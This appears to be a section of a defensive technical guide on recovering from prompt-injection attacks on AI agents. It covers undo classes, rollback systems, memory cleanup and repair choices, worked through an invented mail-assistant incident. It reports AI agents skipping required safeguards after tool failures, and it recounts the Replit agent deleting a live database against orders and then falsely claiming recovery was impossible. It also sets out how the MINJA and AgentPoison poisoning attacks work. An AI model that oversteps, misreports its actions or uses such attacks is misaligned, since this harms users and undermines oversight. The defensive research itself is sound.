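- Whoever has to undo the action already has permission to write that state back, without asking anyone else.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Disclosure always fails the last condition, because the firm can delete a public post but can't make the people who read it forget it. The condition also means a tool can't have one fixed class, since moving a file to a private folder is reversible but moving it to a public one may not be.

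| Class | Example | What to record when the action happens |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Editing a private file | The full earlier version, saved beforehand, and the version just after the edit, so that later changes by other people are visible |
| Compensable | Paying a bill twice | The amount and recipient, the bank's own transaction number, and how to get a refund, by when and at what cost |
| Irreversible | Emailing an invoice to a stranger | The exact content, every recipient and the time, so that the firm knows whom to warn |

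A record of an irreversible action can only help limit the consequences, so any check has to come before the action. Waghmare and Sufi's software requires a person's approval for any action that it doesn't class as read-only or exactly reversible, and it treats an unknown tool as irreversible. They applied these rules to 2,158 recorded agent runs. They could identify the action that achieved the attacker's goal in 29 runs, and the rules would have required approval before all 29 actions. A simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes would have required approval before 18 of them. All 11 extra cases came from treating a web request as a possible way for data to leave. Both approaches would have required approval about 1.6 times per normal run. The recordings can't show whether a person would have refused.

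The same researchers labelled 536 tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between agents and outside software. Of the 203 tools they didn't class as read-only, they put 115 in the least reversible class. These labels are drafts, and the true share of irreversible tools could well be higher, because when one of the two researchers reviewed a sample with help from an AI system, 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were stricter.

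### Checkpoints, logs and compensating actions

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state at one moment. A transaction log lists the changes in order, with the information needed to reverse each one. Restoring a checkpoint is simpler, but it also removes whatever other people have done since.

Waghmare and Sufi tested undoing an agent's edit to a file that a colleague had since edited too. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work. Software that compared all three versions could remove the agent's edit and keep the colleague's when the two were in separate paragraphs, but it left overlapping edits for a person to resolve. In a similar database test, an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database exactly to its starting state, but it also deleted that person's row. Matching the starting state exactly is therefore a poor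 test of recovery on a system that other people use.

When the earlier state is on someone else's server, the firm often has to rely on compensating actions. Database researchers worked out a pattern for this in 1987, the saga, which *POLAR* (2026) describes as the model for several recent agent systems. A long task consists of steps a_1 to a_n, each with a compensating action c_1 to c_n. If the task fails after step k, the software runs

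c_k, c_(k−1), …, c_1

The software has to undo actions in reverse order because later steps can depend on earlier ones. If an agent adds a customer and then an order for that customer, the software has to cancel the order before it deletes the customer.

Someone also has to decide what each compensating action is. *POLAR* works out a possible recovery sequence before the agent acts, so that a person can inspect it before approving the action. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) runs the compensation from a log, in ordinary software outside the agent. Keeping compensation separate from the agent is valuable after an attack, because a model that has just followed an attacker's instructions shouldn't be designing the repair.

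### Why clearing the conversation reverses nothing

A clerk who notices something odd may start a new chat. This removes the hostile text from the context, but the mail server has already delivered the invoices and the file service still has the link. The new chat also has no record of what the assistant did, so the clerk can't use it to list the damage.

Many products have a "restore" or "rewind" function that does more than this, but how much more varies a good deal. Wu and colleagues compared five:

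| System | What it is | What it can restore |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Software for building agents | Messages, intermediate results and the position in the task |
| CrewAI | Software for building teams of agents | Task progress, results and the agents' memory |
| Hermes | A general-purpose agent | Project files and the last turn of the conversation |
| Cline | A coding agent | Project files, the task history, or both |
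| E2B | Isolated cloud machines for agents | Files and working memory, including running programs |

None of them restores a mailbox or a bank account. Wu and colleagues write the state after a rollback at time t as a combination of three parts, which in simplified notation is

X = (S_saved, S_other, W_t)

Restoring a checkpoint returns the state it covers, S_saved, to its old values. The rest of the agent system, S_other, may be in its current state or some other one, and the outside world, W_t, stays as it is at time t. The agent therefore resumes from a combination of states that may never have existed before.

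### AgentRewind and Planarian

Newer systems try to bring more of these parts back together. AgentRewind, from August 2026, restores an agent's context and its working files to the same moment. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe it in these steps:

1. Each time the model is about to generate a decision, the software saves a checkpoint, d_t = (c_t, s_t), where c_t is the context and s_t is the state of the files.
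2. When the agent stops making progress, it can call a rewind tool. It sees a summary of each earlier checkpoint and picks one.
3. It writes a short note on what went wrong and what to try instead.
4. The software restores the files and the context, adds the note, and lets the agent continue. It takes everything before the checkpoint from the log, so no earlier tool call runs again.

The researchers tested it on MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks they adapted from existing benchmarks. Each task has between 5 and 12 requirements, which the agent can't see as a list. After each attempt, the agent learns only the first requirement it failed, and a run ends when it fails the same requirement five times in a row.

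A repair can easily do damage. In one task, the agent has to remove leaked passwords from a project's history and also recover colleagues' unfinished work, which survives only in old versions that no branch points to. Removing the passwords requires deleting old versions, so an agent that does this before recovering the unfinished work permanently destroys that work.

With GPT-5.4, agents completed 87.8% of the tasks with AgentRewind and 62.2% when they could only continue from where they were. AgentRewind also helped with two other kinds of agent software. In another test, on 50 runs that had already failed, continuing each run without AgentRewind rescued 8% of them, and continuing with it rescued 30%.

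They also switched off one part at a time:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Restores files but not the context | 65.9% |
| Keeps no note of the failed attempt | 51.2% |
| Restores the context but not the files | 43.9% |

The figure in the last row is well below the 62.2% for agents that never went back. When an agent has already changed files, it does worse if its context indicates that it hasn't than if its context includes a record of its mistakes.

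These results are impressive for an agent's own errors, but they are little evidence of how well it would recover from attacks. AgentRewind restores only the working folder, and Zhuang and colleagues state that it can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. It also relies on the agent to decide when to go back. A misled agent that is making progress towards the attacker's goal has no reason to go back, and if it did, its note could carry the attacker's instructions into the restored context.

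*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to remote services by combining a checkpoint of the agent's files and running programs with a log of compensating actions for everything the agent changed elsewhere. The remote part so far supports only SQL databases. An intermediary program turns each request into a single transaction that saves the old rows, makes the change, and records which rows it affected. To roll back, it works from the newest change to the oldest, restoring old values and deleting added rows. On 50 database tasks, this added about 3% to the running time.

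The intermediary checks each request before it runs and rejects any that it can't compensate. This rule is sound, but it would prevent a mail assistant from ever sending an email. Planarian's guarantee also assumes that nobody else can read or change the part of the service that the agent uses, which isn't true of a shared invoice folder. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several systems of this kind and concludes that they all still depend on how outside services treat effects that have already reached those services.

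### Choosing what to reverse after an attack

After an attack, the firm wants to reverse the attacker's actions and keep the legitimate ones. SafeHarness instead rolls the agent's files and saved memory back to the latest checkpoint, which also discards any legitimate work done since then. If the hostile text entered before that checkpoint, the restored state still contains it.

*ElephantAgent* (2026) uses a separate model, GPT-6 Astra, to find a better checkpoint. The model reads the verified history of the run and identifies the first step at which hostile instructions entered, and the software restores the latest saved state before that step. This worked in all 10 trials, with a median time of 1.8 seconds, but 10 trials of one scenario are too few to show that the method is reliable. It restores the agent's context but not its working files. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026) reports that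 an attacker's influence can survive in the model server's cache, so even the restored context may not be clean.

A method from El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, examines the individual actions. Another program first has to flag the step where the run seems to have gone wrong. A small language model then walks backwards from there:

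1. It decides whether the step served the user's task.
2. If not, it lists every change that the step successfully made.
3. It names the services involved, and the software fetches their documentation.
4. It uses the documentation to sort the changes into those that an available command can reverse and those that none can.
5. It moves to the previous step, and stops after finding several legitimate steps in a row.

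If the bad steps only read data, the software rewinds the conversation. If they changed anything, it sends a person a report with the sorted list. The software doesn't reverse any changes itself, and El Hamraoui and colleagues leave that feature to future work.

For the mail assistant, this would produce a list of four changes and a note on which ones to undo. That seems a reasonable division of labour for now, because a wrong entry in a report does less harm than a wrong deletion. But the method assumes that every step after the first bad one is also bad. The mail assistant might have finished the clerk's summary between sending the invoices and saving the rule, so the person reading the report would have to check it for legitimate actions.

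El Hamraoui and colleagues also point out that rewinding an agent may not remove the cause of a bad step. If the hostile message is still in the inbox, the rewound agent will read it again. They give the restarted agent a note about what happened, but moving the message out of its reach is safer.

### How restoring can cause new harm

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Bob $500. The agent creates a random reference number and the bank makes the transfer. The agent then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, and the service's malformed reply crashes the agent. The software restores the checkpoint from just before the payment, and the agent pays Bob again.

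Banks defend against this by treating a second request with the same reference as a repeat and not paying it. An ordinary program would normally resend the same request. The restored agent, however, writes a new request with a new reference, so the bank pays again and Bob has $1,000. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this action replay in *ACRFence* and blame the small variations in a model's output, which occur even at temperature zero. But even a perfectly repeatable model would cause the same double payment if a tool generated the reference at random.

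They call the other failure authority resurrection. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a permission that should work only once. The agent uses it to delete Alice's data. An employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval, so its context again shows an unused permission, and tells it to delete Bob's data. If the server checks only that the permission is genuine, it allows the deletion. The records then show one approval and two deletions, but someone will notice the mismatch only by comparing the approval log with the deletion log.

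The researchers tested both failures with the coding agent Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-32B, against simulated services:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Payment, restored after a crash | 10 of 10 trials paid twice |
| Payment, no restore | 0 of 10 paid twice |
| Used permission, server checks only that it is genuine | 2 of 2 accepted |
| Used permission, server keeps a list of used ones | All rejected |

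The researchers ran few trials, and they placed the checkpoint just before the payment, where a restore is most likely to repeat it. But they also found reports of repeated tool calls or similar side effects in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, including duplicate emails and card charges.

Their remedy, ACRFence, sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible action. After a restore, a language model compares each new request with the log, ignoring details such as reference numbers and times:

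- If the request has the same meaning as a logged one, ACRFence returns the recorded reply without sending anything. The agent learns that it has paid Bob, and the bank hears nothing.
- If the meaning differs, for example because the recipient has changed, ACRFence blocks the request and shows the earlier one. To go ahead, someone has to start an explicit new branch, so the log shows that this is a separate attempt.
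- If the request would reuse a spent permission, ACRFence tells the agent so beforehand.

Zheng and colleagues have designed ACRFence but not built it, so nobody knows yet how well it works. The comparing model could also make mistakes, or an attacker could mislead it. Two simpler measures would guard against much of the danger. The server can keep a list of used permissions, as in the test, and the payment software, rather than the agent, can create the reference and store it where a restore doesn't affect it.

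Restoring only part of a system can also make a true record false. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a coding agent removes malware from a project, scans the result and records a pass. If someone then restores the old files but keeps the agent's history, the malware returns while the history still lists the project as clean. Cline lets users restore files and history separately, so this can happen through ordinary use. In attacks on Hermes, Cline and LangGraph, the researchers used rollbacks to get malware past verification, forward mail without permission and make a double payment.

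### When an agent works around a failed safeguard

Agents also recover on their own when a tool fails, by trying another way to finish the task, which may leave out a safeguard. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models tasks with a required protection, such as backing up a file before changing it or scanning a document before uploading it, and made some tools fail.

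| Condition | Runs that dropped a safeguard after a failure |
|---|---|
| The protective tool failed | 41 of 249 (16.5%) |
| A random tool failed | 9 of 247 (3.6%) |

In 39 of those 50 runs, the agent still completed the task, so a user who looked only at the result would have seen nothing wrong. Tool failures explain only part of the problem, because agents also skipped a protection in 84 of 251 runs without any failure. The models differed widely. DeepSeek Flash kept every safeguard in all 36 of its runs with a failed protective tool, while GPT-4.1 mini skipped the protection from the start in 25 of 36.

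Better information didn't reliably help. In a follow-up test, agents went ahead in 68 runs after a verification tool correctly reported that the protection was missing.

The researchers' defence, ARGUS, therefore keeps the requirements outside the model. Ordinary software records which protections each action needs and what evidence exists for them. The evidence applies to one version of a file, so editing the file after a scan makes the scan result invalid. The agent may propose any route, and ARGUS can try it on a copy first. ARGUS then checks the requirements again at each real action.

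Across 864 runs, all 97 losses of protection occurred in the third of runs without ARGUS. A gate of this kind should prevent every loss if all sensitive actions pass through it, so the number of tasks completed is more informative. When protective tools failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks if ARGUS only blocked unsafe actions, and 21 of 33 if ARGUS also reported what was missing and how to supply it.

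This matters during an incident because containment involves deliberately disabling tools. An agent that loses its file-sharing tool may look for another way to share the file. The firm should expect such workarounds from any agent it leaves running with reduced powers.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his account on X, the agent deleted the live database although he had told it not to make any changes. When he asked about recovering the data, it replied that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

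This answer was only a claim, like an agent's account of its actions. The agent may not have checked the backups, and agents often can't access them. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have needlessly rebuilt the data by hand or overwritten the copy he could have restored. An agent can also wrongly report that a deletion is recoverable, and a user who believes that may let the last backup expire.

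An engineer should check the service that holds the data to find out what versions exist, stop any automatic deletion of old ones, and restore into a separate copy. Comparing that copy with known figures, such as the number of customers, shows whether the backup is usable before it replaces anything.

### Undoing the four actions in the invented incident

All the details below are invented. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) finds that people's preferences about how to recover depend on the situation, so no single order of recovery steps suits every incident. The administrator deals with the disclosed invoices first because the attacker can use them at any moment, and restoring the mail from the bin is less urgent.

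She can't get the invoices back. Some mail systems have a recall feature for sent messages, but it usually works only within one organisation. She opens the three attachments in the mail server's log and notes whose names, addresses and bank details they contain.

Next she reads the access record she exported before closing the link. Someone opened the folder at 9:18 and downloaded one more invoice. Closing the link restored the folder's permissions exactly, but the disclosure now covers four customers. If the record had shown no visits, she could have treated the sharing as fully reversed. Without the record, she would have had to assume that someone had downloaded the whole folder.

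She then restores the supplier's message from her copy to a folder that the assistant can't open, and makes the white text visible. If she put the message back in the inbox, the restarted assistant would read it again for its next summary. The tool-call log shows that the assistant binned nothing else.

| Action at 9:14 | Class | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sent three invoices | Irreversible | The firm warns the customers |
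| Created a public link | Reversible until someone used it | Permissions restored, one more invoice disclosed |
| Binned the supplier's message | Reversible | Restored to a protected folder |
| Saved a rule to trust the sender | Not yet settled | Out of use with the rest of the old memory |

The clerk phones the real supplier, which knows nothing about the message. The supplier needs the warning too, since the attacker may be impersonating it to other customers.

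By noon the firm has phoned the four customers and followed up in writing. It tells each one what their invoice contained and when it left the firm, and explains that the recipient is unknown. The attacker's most likely next step is to send a forged invoice with new bank details, which will look convincing because the attacker knows the real amounts and dates. The firm therefore asks customers to take the same precaution as the clerk and confirm any change of bank details by phone.

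The owner also checks whether the firm has to report the incident. If the firm is in the UK and the invoices contain personal data, it must normally tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The firm's contracts may also require it to notify customers sooner.

One customer says a revised invoice arrived an hour ago and a colleague has already paid it. The firm can't reverse that payment, but the customer's bank might still be able to stop it, so the clerk ends the call so the customer can phone the bank.

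## Removing what the attack left behind

While the clerk phones customers, the administrator in the invented incident starts work on the assistant's old memory. The restarted assistant runs without that memory, but the firm would like to restore it because it holds useful notes. It also still contains the attacker's rule, and perhaps entries from later runs that loaded the rule.

Researchers have paid this problem little attention. *Always-On Agents* surveyed 435 works and found a rollback mechanism in only 27. It concludes that researchers study how agents accumulate and retrieve information more than how they correct or discard it.

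### Where to look

In the survey, an agent's persistent state includes its permissions, its credentials and the conditions that trigger it, as well as its memories. A search limited to memory could therefore miss part of an attack.

| Place | How to find the residue | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | Search saved chats for the hostile text and for anything the model generated after reading it | Move the chat out of the agent's reach and start a new one |
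| Long-term memory | List what the attacked run saved, then what later runs saved after loading it | Delete those entries or restore an earlier copy |
| Document index | Look for the hostile document, its copies and the passages that the software extracted from it | Delete the text and its embeddings, then rebuild the index |
| Agent configuration | Compare instructions, add-ons and permissions with the last approved version | Restore that version and replace any exposed keys |
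| Scheduled tasks | List every task with its creation time and the account that created it | Cancel any that nobody can account for |
| Model server's cache | Check whether a session keeps its cache after the software cancels a step | Rebuild the cache or end the session |

### How MINJA poisons a memory

Early attacks on agents' memories assumed that the attacker could write to the memory directly. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an ordinary user could poison a memory just by asking questions. The attack, MINJA, works on agents that share one memory among all users. These agents save past questions with the reasoning they generated, and retrieve the most similar records as examples when a new question arrives.

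Suppose the attacker wants a medical agent to confuse patient A with patient B:

1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds a claim that A's data is now saved under B.
2. The agent generates reasoning based on this claim, looks up B, and saves the question and reasoning.
3. The attacker asks similar questions, shortening the claim each time. The agent keeps looking up B because it retrieves its own earlier records as examples.
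4. Eventually the memory contains a normal question about A, followed by reasoning that leads to B. When a doctor asks about A, the agent may retrieve this record and return B's prescriptions.

The researchers tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o agents that handled health records, online shopping and general questions. For each pair of victim and target, they mixed 10 or 15 attack questions with 30 or 50 harmless ones. On average, 98.2% of the attack questions planted a malicious record, and 76.8% of later questions about the victim led the agent to produce the attacker's reasoning.

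These memories were nearly empty at the start, which probably helped the attacker. On one set of hospital records, increasing the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100 reduced the attack success rate from 68.9% to 31.1%. But the same change left the rate near 98% for the shopping agent.

The planted records are also hard to recognise. A detection prompt written for the hospital attack flagged 131 of 135 attack questions on that set of records, but none of the 135 aimed at the shopping agent. A general prompt caught 53 of those 135 but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless hospital questions. An investigator therefore shouldn't rely on reading the entries to find the planted ones.

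### Poisoned document indexes

AgentPoison, an attack from 2024, can target a document collection as well as an agent's memory. Dong and colleagues describe an attacker planting records that pair a trigger phrase with a harmful output. A question containing the trigger then retrieves those records. The attacker has to get the records into the collection and the trigger into someone else's question, which Dong and colleagues consider unrealistic in many systems. But planting the records may be easy if the index covers incoming mail or a wiki that many people can edit.

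Testing a poisoned index with ordinary questions may reveal nothing wrong, because the harmful records appear only when a question contains the trigger. It is safer to trace every document to its source, remove any the attacker could have written, and rebuild the index from the rest. Deleting the original file isn't enough if the index keeps its own copy of the text.

CoSAI provides separate sample playbooks for MINJA, AgentPoison and Poison-RAG, another attack on retrieval. For recovery in general, its framework recommends cleaning the data, replacing keys and validating the system before putting it back into service.

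### Newer results

Memory poisoning still works on much newer models. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model, including GPT-5.5. In one example, a supplier's PDF gives payment instructions that are valid only until 30 June. The agent saves the instructions without the end date, and in July it sends a payment to an obsolete account.

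The malicious content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases, and in 50.3% it went on to cause the planned harm. The researchers also asked each poisoned agent to repair its memory. Agents succeeded in 56.1% of the poisoned cases, where success meant removing or neutralising the malicious content and keeping every required harmless memory. The request was the same in every case and didn't identify the bad entry, so a person with good logs should do better. Replacing the agent's built-in memory with another memory system changed the repair rate by as much as 41.3 percentage points.

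### Why a verbal correction fails

A user who notices a bad memory may tell the agent to disregard it. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (March 2026) tested whether this works in *From Storage to Steering*. They planted instructions such as "always use Tool X" in agents' memories, where Tool X was the risky version of a tool that also had a safe one. The agents ran GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. They chose the risky tool in 97.2% to 100% of tasks with the malicious memory and in none with a harmless one.

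In another test, the researchers corrected the agents in words after they misbehaved, then gave them more tasks. Agents using each of the three models relapsed every time. The correction hadn't removed the malicious instruction from memory, so the software could retrieve it again for each new task.

The relapse test took place within one continuing session, so the earlier conversation may have contributed to the relapse. A separate persistence test cleared the conversation between sessions and also had a 100% attack success rate, so the memory alone was enough to cause the behaviour. It is still unknown how well a correction would work if the software saved it to memory too.

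Deleting the entry works much better. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that deleting the poison from the store and rerunning retrieval made over 90% of the poisoned responses clean.

### Copies of a deleted entry

Many memory systems use a model to summarize earlier entries and extract facts from them. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a run in which 2,795 conversation turns produced 967 such memories. Deleting the original message does not delete the memories derived from it.

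In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a made-up secret, let the software summarize the agent's messages, and then deleted the message that contained the secret. With one question, they recovered the secret from Qwen2.5-7B in about two thirds of cases. Matched agents that had never received the secret never produced it. When only separate pieces of the secret survived, along with a public rule for combining them, three small models reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases.

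Recovery of the deleted secrets fell to zero in the tested settings when the researchers deleted or rebuilt every summary whose recorded sources included the deleted message. This is the best evidence so far for tracing entries by origin, but the benchmark had complete records of origin, which few firms will have. The benchmark also tested secrets rather than malicious instructions. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that instructions survive summarising quite well. When software summarised text before saving it, only 61% to 64% of their planted instructions reached the memory, but those that did still worked every time.

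A search for entries worded like the deletion request can miss copies of the content being removed. *MemCut* (2026) found that facts linked through a chain of relations were often the easiest to recover after a cleanup, probably because they are worded differently from the request. In one memory system that *MemoryDojo* (2026) examines, retrieving a fact can also bring back the poisoned entry linked to it.

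Deleted text may also survive in unused parts of a database, in index files and in backups. According to *Forget the Lineage*, version 2.2.1 of the memory software mem0 copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table. Any surviving copy of a secret is a risk. A malicious instruction is harmless where the agent can't retrieve it, but restoring a backup can make it retrievable again.

### Cancelled text in the model server's cache

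A server saves some of the model's calculations for each token it has processed in a key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to repeat them at the next step. These calculations still carry information about the text after the software has removed the text from the conversation.

*Aborted but Not Forgotten*, from August 2026, shows that this can undermine a rollback. The problem requires four conditions:

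- Hostile text enters a step that the application later cancels.
- The application removes that step from the conversation.
- The session keeps its old cache.
- The same session later takes a sensitive action.

The attacker doesn't have to cause the rollback or even know about it. In the tests, a model had to deliver a sensitive file to an approved recipient, and the attacker's cancelled text named a different recipient. The tests covered nine variations on each of seven open-weight models. The model sent the file to the attacker in 25 of the 63 cases, although none of the 63 final requests contained the attacker's text. Rebuilding the cache from the approved conversation reduced that number to zero.

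To rule out the length of the cached text as the cause, the researchers replaced only the attacker's words with the same number of neutral tokens. All 25 failures disappeared. Results varied widely by model, with two failing in all nine cases and three in none. The researchers chose the cases and had the models always pick the top-scoring token, so the failure rate of 25 in 63 doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

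Telling the model to distrust cancelled text reduced the failures from 25 to 14 in the 45 cases where the researchers tried it. LangGraph's rollback function made no difference, because it restores the conversation but doesn't control the server's cache. The application has to rebuild the cache, cut it back to the approved length, or restore an earlier copy. Restarting the server also works, but slows down every other user.

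Some systems don't have this problem. For example, vLLM's automatic cache reuses calculations only for text in the current request. The researchers couldn't determine what commercial providers do internally, so their customers should end an affected session rather than rewind it.

### A procedure for removal

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends finding everything derived from a bad entry, invalidating it, removing cached copies and rebuilding from authorised sources. Cleaning up after a poisoned memory takes five steps.

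**1. Trace entries by origin.** Let D_0 be the entries that the attacked run saved. The investigator repeatedly adds whatever later runs saved after loading any of them:

D_(k+1) = D_k ∪ {entries saved by runs that loaded something in D_k}

The search ends when a round finds no new entries. The results may include harmless entries, because a run can load a bad entry without using it. The search can also miss entries if the attacker's text passed through a shared file or another agent, so the investigator should follow those routes too.

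**2. Quarantine the entries.** The software should stop retrieving them before anyone decides which to delete.

The third step is to delete entries derived from what the attack left behind. Some entries have more than one source. *Stashbird* (2026) describes a memory system that keeps a recorded relation if another conversation still supports it and removes it otherwise. The system also withdraws affected summaries until they are regenerated.

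**4. Rebuilding from a trusted copy.** The software should regenerate mixed summaries from their clean sources. A summary of other summaries has to wait until those are clean, and *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) makes this ordering part of the repair.

**5. Test for relapse.** The tester should start fresh sessions and check both which entries the software retrieves and what the agent does, because a task can succeed while a deleted fact still influences the answer.

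Without records of origin, the firm can try to find the guilty entries by experiment. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, replay a harmful event with one memory removed at a time. If h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a safe one, the influence of memory m is

h(original output) − h(output without m)

They combine this score with another that measures how much a memory contradicts similar ones, then delete the highest-ranking memories. On a question-answering agent running GPT-4o, this reduced MINJA's success rate from 70% to 0%. When the same number of memories were deleted at random, the rate was 74%.

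The result depends on how much weight each score gets. No attacks succeeded when influence had a weight of 0.6, but 34% succeeded at 0.4 and 29% at 0.8. The 0.6 setting may just happen to suit these tests. A firm using this method should treat the ranking as a list of suspected items for a person to review.

### Selective deletion or a full reset

Selective deletion keeps useful memories but fails if it misses an entry that can sustain the attack. In Tan and colleagues' tests, it stopped working once poisoned entries made up roughly a quarter of the memory:

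| Agent, running GPT-4o | Poisoned share | Attack success after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering (70% before) | 20% | 0% |
| | 25% | 60% |
| | 50% | 90% |
| Shopping (83.3% before) | 15% | 0% |
| | 24% | 86.7% |
| | 63% | 100% |

When many poisoned entries agree, removing one at a time changes little because the others produce the same behaviour, and the entries no longer look unusual. Tan and colleagues suggest a rollback or a cleanup of the whole memory in such cases. The number of agreeing entries at which individual removal stops working probably depends on the attack and the memory system.

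Results that favour selective deletion can depend on the scoring. *memorywire* (2026) describes a test of seven recovery procedures on a memory with 30 malicious entries. The score combines how much poison a procedure removes, how much useful memory it keeps and how well it prevents the poison from returning. Deleting everything that came from an untrusted source scored highest, at 0.64 out of 1. Wiping the memory always scores zero because it keeps nothing useful, but a mail assistant with a few dozen notes might lose very little if its memory were wiped.

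No automatic method that preserved the memory could remove instructions embedded in a legitimate entry from a trusted source, since deleting the entry would also delete a true fact. A person has to separate the instructions from the fact.

Restoring a copy from before the attack is usually the best choice for a small firm, because it also removes entries that the investigator failed to trace. If the attack began long ago, a rollback would discard too much, so selective deletion makes more sense, provided the firm has good records of where each entry came from. If the firm has neither a clean backup nor good records, it should wipe the memory, though even a complete wipe leaves document indexes and scheduled tasks untouched.

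### Removing the trust rule in the invented incident

This example is invented. The memory log shows that two scheduled runs loaded the attacker's rule before the administrator suspended the assistant at 9:23. Neither run sent anything, but each saved a summary of the firm's supplier contacts. One summary repeats the claim that mail from the attacker's address is trustworthy. The other includes the words "the supplier's new contact can skip the usual checks".

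A search for the attacker's address finds the rule and the first summary but misses the second, which contains no address. Tracing by origin finds all three. No other run loaded any of them, so the trace ends there.

The old memory has 58 entries. The administrator quarantines the three bad ones and compares the remaining 55 with the previous night's backup, which matches exactly. Four of the 55 came from outside mail, so she reads those herself and finds only opening hours and delivery dates. She then restores the backup and keeps the old memory with the evidence.

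She removed the supplier's message from the mailbox at 9:40, but the mail search index still holds its text, so she deletes that text and excludes the protected folder from the index. The clerk's original chat also contains the hidden instructions, so she moves it out of the assistant's reach. She finds that the configuration matches the approved version and that nobody has added a scheduled task. The firm rents its model and can't inspect the server's cache, but she ended the old sessions during containment.

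She tests for relapse with simulated tools and a harmless message from the attacker's address asking for a change of bank details. With a copy of the poisoned memory, the assistant accepts the change without a warning in 14 of 20 fresh sessions, so the test can detect the rule's effect. With the restored memory, it accepts the change without a warning in none of 20.

Twenty clean runs alone would be compatible with a relapse rate of up to about 14%. The saved contexts are stronger evidence, because none contains the rule or either summary. The administrator lets the assistant load the restored memory but keeps the tool for saving new entries disabled.

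## Repairing the system and testing the repair

The mail assistant in the invented incident can now read mail and load its old memory, but it can't send, share, delete or save anything. The firm wants to restore some of those functions. Because another hostile message could arrive at any time, it first has to choose a repair and test it.

### What each repair guarantees

A repair can limit what the assistant is able to do, which may guarantee that an attack fails, or it can change what the model is likely to generate, which only makes a successful attack less likely. The times below are rough estimates for a small firm that rents its model.

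| Repair | Guarantee | Time to apply | What it may break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a permission | The assistant can't take that action, whatever the model generates | Minutes | Every task that needs the action |
| Check tool arguments in code | The software blocks every call that breaks a written rule | Hours to days | Legitimate calls that the rule didn't foresee |
| Change the instructions | None | Minutes | Behaviour that depended on the old wording |
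| Add a filter for hostile text | None against new attacks | Hours to days | Harmless mail that looks suspicious |
| Train the model further | None | Weeks, if the provider allows it | Other skills of the model |
| Replace the model | None | Hours, plus testing | Instructions and tools that suited the old model |

A check in code protects only against the actions it covers. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares such checks to a reference monitor, a mechanism from the 1970s that approves or refuses access to a resource. A reference monitor has to check every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to verify. A firm that checks outgoing mail but lets the assistant open any web address has left a way around the check.

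Some checks also depend on labels that record where text came from. These systems usually label whatever the user types as trusted, so if the clerk pastes a stranger's text into a request, that text is mislabeled from the start.

The effort a repair takes varies a good deal. Progent, a system that checks each tool call against rules about permitted tools and arguments, can sit between an existing agent and its tools without changing the agent. CaMeL, which fixes the plan before the agent reads untrusted text, requires rewriting the agent. Narisetty and colleagues cite results in which CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens.

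Replacing the model with a more capable one takes little work, but the new model may not be harder to mislead. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, found that the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash had remarkably low resistance to prompt injection despite high scores on standard capability tests.

For most firms, it is best to first remove unneeded permissions, then write code checks for the dangerous ones that remain, and treat instructions and filters as extras that reduce the number of attempts.

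### Repairing flaws that a model triggers

Writing a good check is hard. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,888 known vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components. Only 41 of them required the attack to pass through something the model did, such as generating a database query that other software then ran. Of those 41, 51.2% were rated critical.

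The researchers then gave the flaws to five automatic repair programs, each run with four models. A patch counted as a success only if the software still built, blocked every test attack, and passed every test of its normal functions. On average, each pairing of program and model repaired 25.8% of the 41 flaws, compared with about 36.6% of 75 other flaws in similar software that an attacker could exploit without using the software's language model. The best pairing, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, fixed 22 of the 41.

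The success rates below pool the attempts of all the programs and models:

| How the flaw works | Flaws | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Software runs code or a formula that the model generated | 20 | 34% |
| Software runs a database query that the model generated | 7 | 12% |
| The model chooses a tool or its arguments | 7 | 10% |
| Software displays the model's output unsafely | 4 | 8% |
| Software parses the output or passes it on unsafely | 3 | 55% |

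The last two groups are too small to compare with confidence. The mail assistant's problem resembles the third group, where nine out of ten attempts failed.

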